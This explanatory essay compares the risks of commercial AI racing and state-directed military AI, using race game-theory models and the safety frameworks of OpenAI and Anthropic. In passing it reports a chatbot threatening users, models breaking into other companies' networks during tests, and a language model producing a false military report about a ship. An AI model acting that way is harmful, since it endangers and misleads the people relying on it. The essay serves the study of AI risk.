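# Commercial competition in AI and state-directed military AI: which is the greater risk?

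## What exactly is being compared, and who has made the comparison?

Commercial competition and military use are two of the main dangers people see in artificial intelligence (AI). Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build general-purpose AI and compete for customers, investors and technical leadership. Governments use AI to find targets, sift intelligence, steer drones and plan operations. Some writers on AI safety argue that the companies' rush to market is at least as dangerous as military use, because competition weakens safety and relies on personal data. Others answer that military AI is already used to kill people and could help start a war between nuclear powers.

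Commercial competition and state-directed military AI are hard to compare partly because competition is a pressure on the people who build AI, while military AI is a kind of AI that people build. Both terms therefore need careful definition.

### The two sides, and some terms

The commercial race is competition between AI companies for revenue, users, investment or a technical lead that pushes each company to move faster than it otherwise would. A company that sells AI without this pressure from rivals is not in the race. One example of the race is Microsoft's launch of its AI-powered search engine in February 2023, when its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced: "A race starts today." *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) recounts that within weeks the company's chatbot had threatened to harm users.

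State-directed military AI is AI that a government builds, commissions or adapts for weapons, targeting, intelligence or command, whoever writes the code. One example is the US military's Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, which is software that sorts information and proposes actions, such as targets, to a human who decides. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, reports Maven's use in Iran, Iraq, Syria, Ukraine and Yemen, and names the data-analysis company Palantir as lead contractor. Palantir works on Maven for profit, but Maven counts as state-directed because the government sets its purpose.

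The borderline case is a commercial model that an army licenses. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of documents that the news site obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage", among other aims, and to refine their models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. On the definition above, the version that the army adapts is state-directed military AI, but the same company's public chatbot is not. The two may share an underlying model, in which case a flaw in that model can affect both.

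A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable in existence at a given time, so the models that qualify change as newer ones appear. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses the wider term "frontier AI", which also covers specialised models, robots and agents. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. For example, an agent asked to repair a faulty program can open the files, change them, run the tests and try again if the tests fail.

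An externality is a harm that falls on people other than the one whose decision causes it. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of emissions, where companies and individuals weigh their own profit and convenience but the climate damage affects everyone. An AI company that releases a model a month early keeps the extra sales, while strangers suffer much of the harm if the model does any. When several rivals face that temptation, the result can be a race to the bottom, in which each lowers its safety standards because the others might. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar definition but refers only to "actors", so states can be in such a race as well as companies. The opposite is a race to the top, in which good safety practice wins staff, customers or reputation, and rivals copy it.

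In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make other states feel less safe, so they arm too. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the Cold War as a security dilemma in which each superpower saw the other's nuclear arsenal as a threat to its survival and built more weapons, though neither wanted the resulting danger. Companies face nothing quite like this, because a company that loses may go bankrupt or sell itself to a rival, while a state that loses may face conquest. That threat probably changes how much danger a state's leaders will accept.

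### From Bill Joy to the two AI races

The contrast between dangerous technology from governments and dangerous technology from companies is older than today's AI industry. Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, drew it in *Why the future doesn’t need us*, a *Wired* article about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, including intelligent machines. He wrote that the technologies behind nuclear, biological and chemical weapons "were and are largely military, developed in government laboratories", while the new technologies had clear commercial uses and were being developed "almost exclusively" by companies. Joy thought this mattered because financial rewards and competitive pressure drove the work forward, and nobody stood to make money by publicising the dangers.

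Joy feared self-replication most, because a machine or organism that copies itself can spread without limit, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also feared that individuals and small groups would get hold of the means of mass destruction. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but he thought knowledge alone would be enough for the new technologies. Companies appear in the essay mainly as the source of the tools, so it would be a stretch to read the present argument into it.

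Joy did not think that governments had managed their own dangerous technology well either. He retells the making of the atomic bomb as a warning. The project was urgent because scientists feared that Hitler might get the weapon first, yet they carried on after Germany's defeat. They went ahead with the first test although an early calculation had suggested that it might set fire to the atmosphere, and a revised one still put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. By 1955 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs. So Joy is a precedent for contrasting state laboratories with companies, but not for claiming that companies are worse.

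Frontier AI also fits his scheme only halfway. Companies build most of it, as he expected of the new technologies. But its core, as the World Internet Conference notes, is typically a model that takes large amounts of data and computing resources to train, and in that respect it looks more like a nuclear programme than like something a small group could make from knowledge alone. (If the developer then publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download, Joy's worry about small groups returns.)

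Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, sort catastrophic AI risks into four sources: malicious use, accidents in organisations, AI systems that humans can no longer control, and the "AI race". They divide the race into a military arms race and a corporate race, and discuss each separately.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a military AI race and a corporate one, but do not rank them. In their account of the military race, armies adopt autonomous weapons, AI for cyberattacks and automatic retaliation because commanders fear a faster enemy. A false alarm could then set off strikes and counterstrikes too quickly for humans to step in. In their account of the corporate race, companies put being first to market ahead of safety, and they replace workers with AI because their rivals do, until people depend on systems they no longer understand. They think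 failing to stop "AI races", in the plural, "would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe". In both races, they see decisions that make sense for each competitor leaving everyone worse off.

Not every scheme compares a commercial race with a military one. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), an analysis of OpenAI's safety policy, quotes the categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks that researchers have described. One category covers "AI developers or state-like actors" who compete by rushing AI systems out, and a separate one covers weapons. A government that rushed an untested model into service would fall in the same category as a company that did so, while an autonomous drone would count as a weapon even if its makers had not rushed.

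The comparison between the commercial race and military AI cuts across those categories, so people on both sides of the debate could fairly cite the same death as evidence. This could happen if a company rushed out a model to beat a rival, and an army then used that model to pick a target and chose the wrong one.

### The argument in premises

Nobody has to accept the whole case against the companies or none of it. Written out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

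1. Competition for profit makes companies take more risk than society would accept.
2. Those companies build the most capable AI systems and the most widely used ones.
3. The race rewards companies for taking in ever more personal data.
4. Military AI is narrower than the companies' systems, or armies adopt it more slowly, or they keep it under better control.

Therefore the commercial race is at least as dangerous as state-directed military AI.

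The premise about profit applies the externality argument to AI. It compares what companies do with what society would want, but not with what armies do. An army in a security dilemma might go further beyond what society would want. The premise about capability and use concerns the scale of harm. A fault in a very capable model could do more damage than a fault in a simple one, and a fault in a widely used model reaches everyone who uses it. The premise about personal data concerns a different sort of harm, loss of privacy, which is widespread and continuous and need not kill anyone. Governments can also benefit from this loss, because they are among the customers of data brokers, companies that collect personal data from many sources and sell it.

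The premise about military AI combines three claims, and some could be true while others are false. "Narrower" fairly described Maven at the start. A conversation published by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, describes the early project as a tool for finding objects in drone footage, at a time when in one case five people spent all day watching a single screen. The contracts of July 2025 brought language models into the American military, and these are broader because they can draft a report on any subject. Outsiders can check very little of the claim about control. The Intercept found that a February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract has a section on "System Oversight", which the government had blacked out entirely. The documents it received on Google's and xAI's equivalent deals contain no such section.

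Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because a narrow system can still do harm. A program that only proposes targets can contribute to deaths when it works as its makers intended, whereas a chatbot mostly does harm when something goes wrong or someone misuses it. The conclusion follows only if the companies' greater reach and capability outweigh the fact that armies use AI to hurt people on purpose. That may well be true for a frontier model that could cause a catastrophe by accident, but it is much less obvious for the systems that most people use most of the time.

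Karpf accepts the argument's premise about profit. Hendrycks and colleagues also accept it but do not rank the two races. Biddle and Lennard reject the order of priorities that usually comes with the argument's conclusion.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026), the media scholar Dave Karpf replies to an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei had written that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and so make serious harm from AI more acute. "Yes, absolutely," Karpf answers. He thinks a few companies racing for market share and investors' cash with no outside restraint are "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". He grants that Amodei's worry is sincere, but notes that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". Although Karpf states the premise about profit strongly, his dispute with Amodei is over who should regulate the companies,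 so agreeing with him does not settle whether military AI is the greater risk.

The journalist Sam Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026), published eleven days later, responds to the same month's alarm about AI by directing attention to the military. Biddle writes that politicians, the technology industry and the press were all asking whether rogue AI would end humanity, but that few "seem to be asking this question of the Department of Defense." OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests, and many observers took this as a sign that the machines had bad intentions. Biddle likens the tests to a guided missile that veers off course after humans have launched it. He finds the industry's accounts of how a language model could kill everyone vague, and contrasts them with a case from that spring, when an American military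 analyst used a language model to produce a false report about a Chinese ship and the armed forces prepared to intercept the ship.

Lennard (2026) had made a related complaint two weeks earlier in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. Lennard's list of neglected harms includes both "AI war machines" and data centres, and the main target is the executives who profit from them. It would therefore be wrong to count Lennard among those who think the companies are the smaller problem.

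Two large 2026 reports on AI risk lend some support to Biddle's claim that military AI is neglected. The World Internet Conference calls military uses an important part of AI safety governance but leaves them out, in keeping with its chosen focus. Bengio and colleagues, advised by more than a hundred experts, devote none of their eight chapters on particular risks to military use. They cover only risks that arise at the frontier of general-purpose AI, and they intend their report to complement other assessments. A gap in two civilian reports is narrower than the general silence Biddle describes, and in 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues put the military race ahead of the corporate one and gave it several pages.

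### Four meanings of "greater risk"

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "greater". A danger can be greater because it is more likely, more severe, closer in time, or more worth working on. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, which leaves out timing and where effort would do the most good.

The figures below are invented, only to show how the ranking can change while the facts stay the same. They describe one possible disaster from commercial competition and one from state-directed military AI over the next twenty years. Both would meet a common definition of catastrophic harm: more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation.

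| Invented figures | Commercial race | State-directed military AI | Which comes out "greater" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the disaster | 10% | 2% | Commercial race |
| Deaths if it happens | 2 million | 50 million | Military AI |
| Most likely year | 2040 | 2030 | Military AI |
| Chance multiplied by deaths | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | Military AI |
| Share of that toll that an extra $100 million of safety work removes | 0.1% | 0.01% | |
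| Lives the extra work saves, on average | 200 | 100 | Commercial race |

With these numbers, the companies are more likely to cause a disaster, but one caused by the armies would be worse. Multiplying the chance of each disaster by its deaths gives an expected toll five times higher for the armies. Yet a donor with $100 million would prevent more deaths, on average, by funding work on the companies, because the money would remove a ten times larger share of the danger there.

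The last comparison is also the easiest to reverse. If the extra money removed 0.03% of the military danger instead of 0.01%, it would save 300 lives there and the donor should switch. The two options tie at 0.02%. Biddle's complaint is relevant to this percentage because when few people work on a danger, the next person to join them may find easy improvements that nobody has tried. But armies keep secrets, and a problem may be neglected because outsiders cannot work on it.

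Timing should be considered separately because it affects which response is sensible. The World Internet Conference, writing only about civilian AI, recommends prompt response and containment for harms that are already frequent and spread quickly, and testing before release for harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse. A harm that is already happening also doesn't have to be discounted by an uncertain probability. Lennard's argument relies on this point, as does the argument that starts from the people military AI has already helped to kill.

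The table has another gap, which works against critics of the commercial race. It counts only deaths, so the premise about personal data scores zero even if it is true. Anyone who wants to include privacy in the comparison has to say how much loss of privacy, for how many people, would be as bad as a death.

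## In theory, do companies or states take more risk when they compete?

Researchers have studied AI races with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Most of their models fit two companies or two countries equally well, because the equations contain only a few quantities, such as how far ahead the leader is and how much each side would mind losing. Whether companies or states take more risk depends on the values of these quantities in each case.

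### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out one of the simplest of these models. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety precautions, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

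Each team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse the team considers a rival's safe win than its own. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − d, because it has to make up the gap by skimping on precautions. If it goes just below that level, it wins, and its chance of avoiding disaster is about s − d. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s, which is the chance that the leader's AI is safe multiplied by what a rival's success is worth to the follower. So the follower refrains from undercutting when

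s − d ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses a safety level of d/e, up to a maximum of 1, where d is the size of its lead and e is how much the rivals dread each other's success. Precautions are therefore weakest when the race is close and that dread is strong.

The figures below are invented. With a gap of 0.1, the leader could be ten percentage points safer than its rival and still tie with it.

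| Invented figures | Gap d | Enmity e | Leader's safety d/e | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Two states | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 67% |
| Two companies in a closer race | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |

In the first row, the follower chooses a safety level of 0.4. Overtaking and staying behind are then both worth 0.4 to the follower, and it would overtake if the leader became any more careful. The gap between the two states is three times as large as the gap between the companies, which reduces the states' risk, but their enmity is 4.5 times as high, so they take more risk overall. The third row changes only the companies' gap. When that gap falls below about 0.067, the companies take more risk than the states.

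So companies could take more risk than states if their race were closer, even if states hate losing more.

### More rivals and better information

Armstrong and colleagues also allow more teams and vary what the teams know. They assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum, µ. A higher maximum means that skill matters more to winning and corner-cutting matters less. With a maximum of 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

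| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding rivals raises the danger in every row. A team's own recklessness harms it only if it wins, which is less likely when it has more rivals. When no team knows any capability, each chooses a safety level of µ/(en), where e is enmity and n is the number of teams, so the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. Nine companies with an enmity of 0.2 are then as dangerous as two states with an enmity of 0.9. The number of teams matters here because many companies but few states could compete at the frontier.

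The exception is a race in which each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough. Extra teams then make the race safer, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues found it surprising that better information could increase the danger. When everyone knows everyone's capability, two well-matched teams can see that a small cut in precautions would decide the race. When teams know only their own capability, a strong team assumes it is probably ahead and can be careful. But when enmity is low, more information can reduce the danger. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they also know each other's.

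AI companies sell access to many of their models, so rivals can test them, while armies usually keep their systems secret. Whether this openness makes the companies' race more dangerous depends on how much they mind losing.

### Why companies spend too little on safety

Companies in most industries have reasons to make safe products even if they care only about profit. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, lists the main ones. Customers who know a product is dangerous will pay less for it or buy something else. Accidents damage a company's reputation, victims can sue, and governments may respond with burdensome rules. Askell and colleagues think these pressures also apply to AI companies, but less strongly.

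Customers are a weak check because they can't judge how safe a complex AI system is, just as airline passengers can't inspect aviation software. Waiting to see what goes wrong after release works poorly if the first serious failure is irreversible. Many victims may not be customers, like a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes. The harm may also be too diffuse for anyone to sue over. Askell and colleagues give the example of declining trust in online sources, which nobody could easily trace to one company.

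Liability has a further limit, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company with $100 billion in assets could earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model early, but that doing so adds a 1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the early release is a bad deal for society. But the most the company can lose is its $100 billion, and a 1% chance of that is worth only $1 billion. Even if courts worked perfectly, it would pay the company to go ahead. (These figures are invented too.)

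The argument so far would also apply to a company with no rivals. Competition adds a reason to be first. An early company may win customers who then find it hard to switch, and it can hire scarce researchers or buy scarce computer chips before others do. Every month of testing puts those advantages at risk. After a race to the bottom, the companies may be in roughly the same positions as before, but with more dangerous products. Askell and colleagues compare this with a price war, which also hurts the companies but mostly benefits their customers.

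Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make companies in established industries bear more of the consequences of their failures. If so, competition doesn't always make companies take too much risk. It does in AI while these restraints are weak, but the effect would shrink as they grew stronger.

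A more recent paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. It supports the point about numbers, because in the model, splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts spending towards speed and makes catastrophe more likely. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it loses little by joining the race and might come first.

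That reasoning doesn't depend on profit. A government that expected its rivals to press on regardless could reason the same way.

### Races between states

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, adapt the model of Armstrong and colleagues to two states that are developing a dangerous military technology. Their main change is to add luck. A state's performance, k, is still its capability minus its safety level, but the better performer no longer always wins. The chance that state 1 wins is

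exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)),

where m is the race's decisiveness. At m = 0, the race is a coin toss. If one state's performance is 0.1 higher than the other's, it wins 62% of the time when m is 5 and 99% of the time when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches the d/e of the earlier model.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since cutting corners is more likely to help a competitor win. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939–40, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were far more confident that a bomb was achievable. Spending rose steeply, and a smaller share of the effort went into safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness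 when a technology builds on an existing one. By that reasoning, a race between companies to improve existing language models may be more decisive, and therefore more dangerous, than a race between states to find an entirely new kind of weapon.

Luck also changes the effect of information. Public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy when the race is highly decisive, as Armstrong and colleagues found for high enmity, but less dangerous when the race is less decisive. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the United States, believing it was behind, built its own quickly. By the time the Americans discovered the mistake in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. This case can show that the mechanism is plausible, but a case that fits the model so neatly is weak evidence for the model as a whole.

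According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, states may have high enmity because they are already bitter rivals or because the technology is so powerful that losing would put their security at risk. Even bitter rivals have little reason to cut many corners over a slightly better fighter jet. An AI program that sorts drone footage a bit faster than the enemy's is more like the jet, so the model predicts only modest risk-taking over it. The model would predict more risk-taking over a system that could disable the enemy's nuclear weapons.

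*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that states in a geopolitical contest value being ahead of their rivals over being safe in absolute terms, because defeat is an immediate threat and losing control of AI is a more distant one. In its account, a state that pauses alone becomes less secure, so each side cuts its safety effort to the minimum, whatever the other does.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. It models two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every economically important field. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each prefers to pause even if the other races. If they think it would be somewhat less bad, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do so. In other cases, the leader pauses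 while the laggard races to catch up, or both race. Both are most likely to race when they are nearly level.

Their argument also shows why it is hard to say that states have more enmity than companies. Suppose that, for a competitor, winning safely is worth 1, coming second is worth W less, and a disaster is worth −C. On the scale of Armstrong and colleagues, its enmity is then W/(1 + C). A state that would lose everything by coming second has a W of 1. But if it also thinks a disaster would be four times as bad as winning is good, its enmity is only 0.2, the same as that of the companies in the first table.

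If a company would go bankrupt by losing the race, and a disaster could do no worse than bankrupt it, then W is 1, C is 0 and its enmity is 1. On these assumptions the company would be more reckless than the state at any gap smaller than 1. This is an extreme case, because a company that comes second may still do good business, and its managers would die in a global catastrophe like everyone else. The reasoning is more convincing for a disaster that kills a million strangers, most of whom could never collect damages. A government has some reason to care about those deaths if the dead are its own citizens. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect democracies to care more than autocracies, though in their model a democracy is less cautious against an autocracy than against another democracy.

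State leaders may think defeat is worse than disaster. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote an earlier strategy paper on the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Anyone who meant that literally had an enmity above 1, which Armstrong and colleagues leave out of their model. It is much harder to imagine a chief executive who would prefer the end of the world to a competitor's success.

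### No authority above states

A government can impose the same rule on all the companies in its territory, so none of them loses ground to another among them by obeying it. Suppose the law in the two-company example required a safety level of at least 0.9. The follower could no longer overtake by dropping its safety to 0.4. The leader, with its gap of 0.1, could raise its safety almost to 1 and still win. The chance of disaster would fall from 50% to nearly zero, and the same company would come first.

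Nobody can impose such a rule on the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues point out that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is difficult "outside the bounds of the sovereign state". This is probably the best theoretical reason to worry more about states. Even if companies and states were equally reckless when unregulated, companies would be easier to correct.

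The advantage is smaller than it looks, though. Askell and colleagues note that AI companies can move abroad fairly easily, so governments that regulate them may find themselves competing to offer the lightest rules. A government that fears a foreign rival also has a reason to leave its own companies alone. Rendall and colleagues report that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. If that fear decides policy, the authority above the companies is itself in a race, and it may not use its power. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes one race among a handful of companies and another between two superpowers, and considers neither "in any meaningful sense regulated". (What laws and treaties can actually achieve is a separate question.)

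*The IAEA Solution*, a model of technology races, shows that rivals such as states can sometimes make a pact that both have reason to keep, even without an authority above them to enforce it. The laggard gives up one kind of technology, and in exchange the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards for being first are high, such a pact works only for some sizes of gap between the two.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that both superpowers are racing to superintelligence. They see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to it, and they think the American technology industry has promoted much of the talk of a race. If they are right, there is less of a race for a world government to stop, so the lack of one matters less for now. But they warn that China may feel compelled to join in if the idea of a race takes hold.

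### What the simple models leave out

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, there is a single winner, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Neither assumption fits the AI industry well. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that late entrants to a market often do better than the pioneers, because they can learn from the pioneers' research and mistakes. They also think AI may be a perpetual race, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead and none finally wins. A smaller reward for being first would make the commercial race safer. But if several companies release powerful models, any of those models could cause a disaster.

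Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's precautions matter. If the winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety, and neither side knows its capability, two states with an enmity of 0.9 cut their precautions by 45% compared with a race in which only the winner's precautions count. At an enmity of 0.2, the same formula gives a cut of only 10%. The loser benefits from its own precautions only because they help its rival succeed safely, and a bitter enemy places little value on that. Allowing for harm caused by the loser therefore makes states look riskier relative to companies, provided that states have the higher enmity.

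A large gap isn't always as reassuring as the d/e rule suggests. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that learn over time how to use a technology more safely and must decide whether to wait. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard doesn't use the risky version unless it catches up. But if they are very hostile and the laggard is capable, it uses the risky version even while behind, and the danger falls if it catches up.

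Safety may not always slow a competitor down. If customers wanted safer AI badly enough, precautions would help a company win, and competition could make AI safer. An army also wants weapons that don't misfire on its own troops. But in both cases, the buyer is paying mainly for its own protection. It may not pay for precautions that protect only outsiders, which are the ones the externality argument is about.

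The models also assume that competitors weigh the risks sensibly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a simplified race. In each round a player could move one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. Unsafe moves paid more immediately, but they increased the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had expected more caution at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 players, people were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had just done so. The evidence on falling behind was weaker, as the main effect of race position was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The players risked only their own winnings,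 so the experiment can't show how people behave when strangers bear the danger.

The assumption that may matter most is that each side chooses once and can't respond to its rival later. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop this assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two companies can each set their speed anywhere from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race) and change it at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate g between 0 and 1. As long as the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. Each company's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

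If the risk per unit of time is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research, the outcome depends on how that risk compares with two cut-offs. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), companies that start level with safety research can't sustain a joint slowdown. If it is above (1 − g)α, they can, and an all-out race is no longer stable. Between the cut-offs, either outcome is possible, depending partly on what each company expects the other to do. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

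In this model, unlike the earlier ones, stronger rivalry can make restraint easier to sustain. If β rises from 1 to 1.8, so that each side's progress hurts the other more, the lower cut-off falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the upper one does not change. Rivals who mostly cancel out each other's gains have little to win by racing together, so even a small risk can make a joint slowdown worth keeping. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If β is closer to α for states than for companies, states could sustain restraint at lower levels of risk. They could also get stuck in a race, because an all-out race remains stable up to the same upper cut-off.

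This kind of restraint depends on each side noticing when the other speeds up. If a company can hide its newest models until it releases them, it can build a lead before its rival reacts, and a long enough delay can make a joint slowdown impossible at moderate levels of risk. In a related model where stopping is permanent, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that companies race until disaster strikes if they have too little trust in each other's rationality. Companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators track their unreleased models. A government would probably be more reluctant to let a rival's inspectors into a secret weapons programme, even if inspections would make both governments safer.

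## Have AI companies cut back on safety because of their rivals?

AI companies have weakened some of their safety promises, and Anthropic has named competition as one of its reasons. It is harder to show that competition has made any company test its models less or protect them less well.

Game-theory models of AI races describe the precautions competitors take, but public documents mostly record what companies promise. A company may also cut back for reasons other than competition, such as to save money or drop a rule that didn't work. The ideal study would compare frontier developers that face fierce competition with similar ones that face little, but all the leading developers are in the same race. The main evidence is therefore the companies' own explanations and the wording of their rules, some of which explicitly mention rivals.

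### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The second version, from April 2025, sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also reduce the risks during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can approve or reject the recommendations.

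When OpenAI announced this version, it said that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

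The clause is good evidence that OpenAI expects its safeguards to depend partly on what rivals do. But it only permits OpenAI to weaken them, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced that it has used the clause. If every company had such a clause and kept to it, none could start a race to the bottom, because each could weaken its safeguards only after a rival did, and would have to keep them stronger than the rival's. But if one developer has no such rule, the others can lower their safeguards almost to its level. The condition about overall risk may not do much to prevent this, because a slightly safer model adds little to the danger when a dangerous one is already on the market.

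Although a careless rival gives OpenAI a reason to relax its rules, the company has an older promise to cooperate in some cases. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, which commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first.

The analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also points out that the April 2025 version did not yet specify the responses to Critical capabilities. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was about to finish, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards. Between those dates, OpenAI announced that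 it was rewriting the framework, so the clause about rivals may change too.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic went further than OpenAI, because it withdrew a promise that had not depended on what other companies did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes this public promise, first made in September 2023, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels".

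On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps the new approach. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Of the recommendations, the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It does promise to delay its models in some circumstances, which depend on its competitors:

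| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that none of them will soon match its highly capable model | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all those with such models can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay as needed until it does |
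| It has strong evidence that one of them uses a much better protection, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" here means, roughly, that the model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that automated research has doubled the pace of AI progress.

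The table leaves out the case that worries critics of the commercial race, in which a careless competitor's model is as capable as Anthropic's. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and cannot show that the risk is contained. If no rival is close, it must wait. If a rival with weak safeguards is about to release an equally capable model, it no longer has to. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to wait in both cases. This is the clearest causal evidence in the documents, because Anthropic's model is equally dangerous in both cases and only the rival changes. Anthropic does say it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

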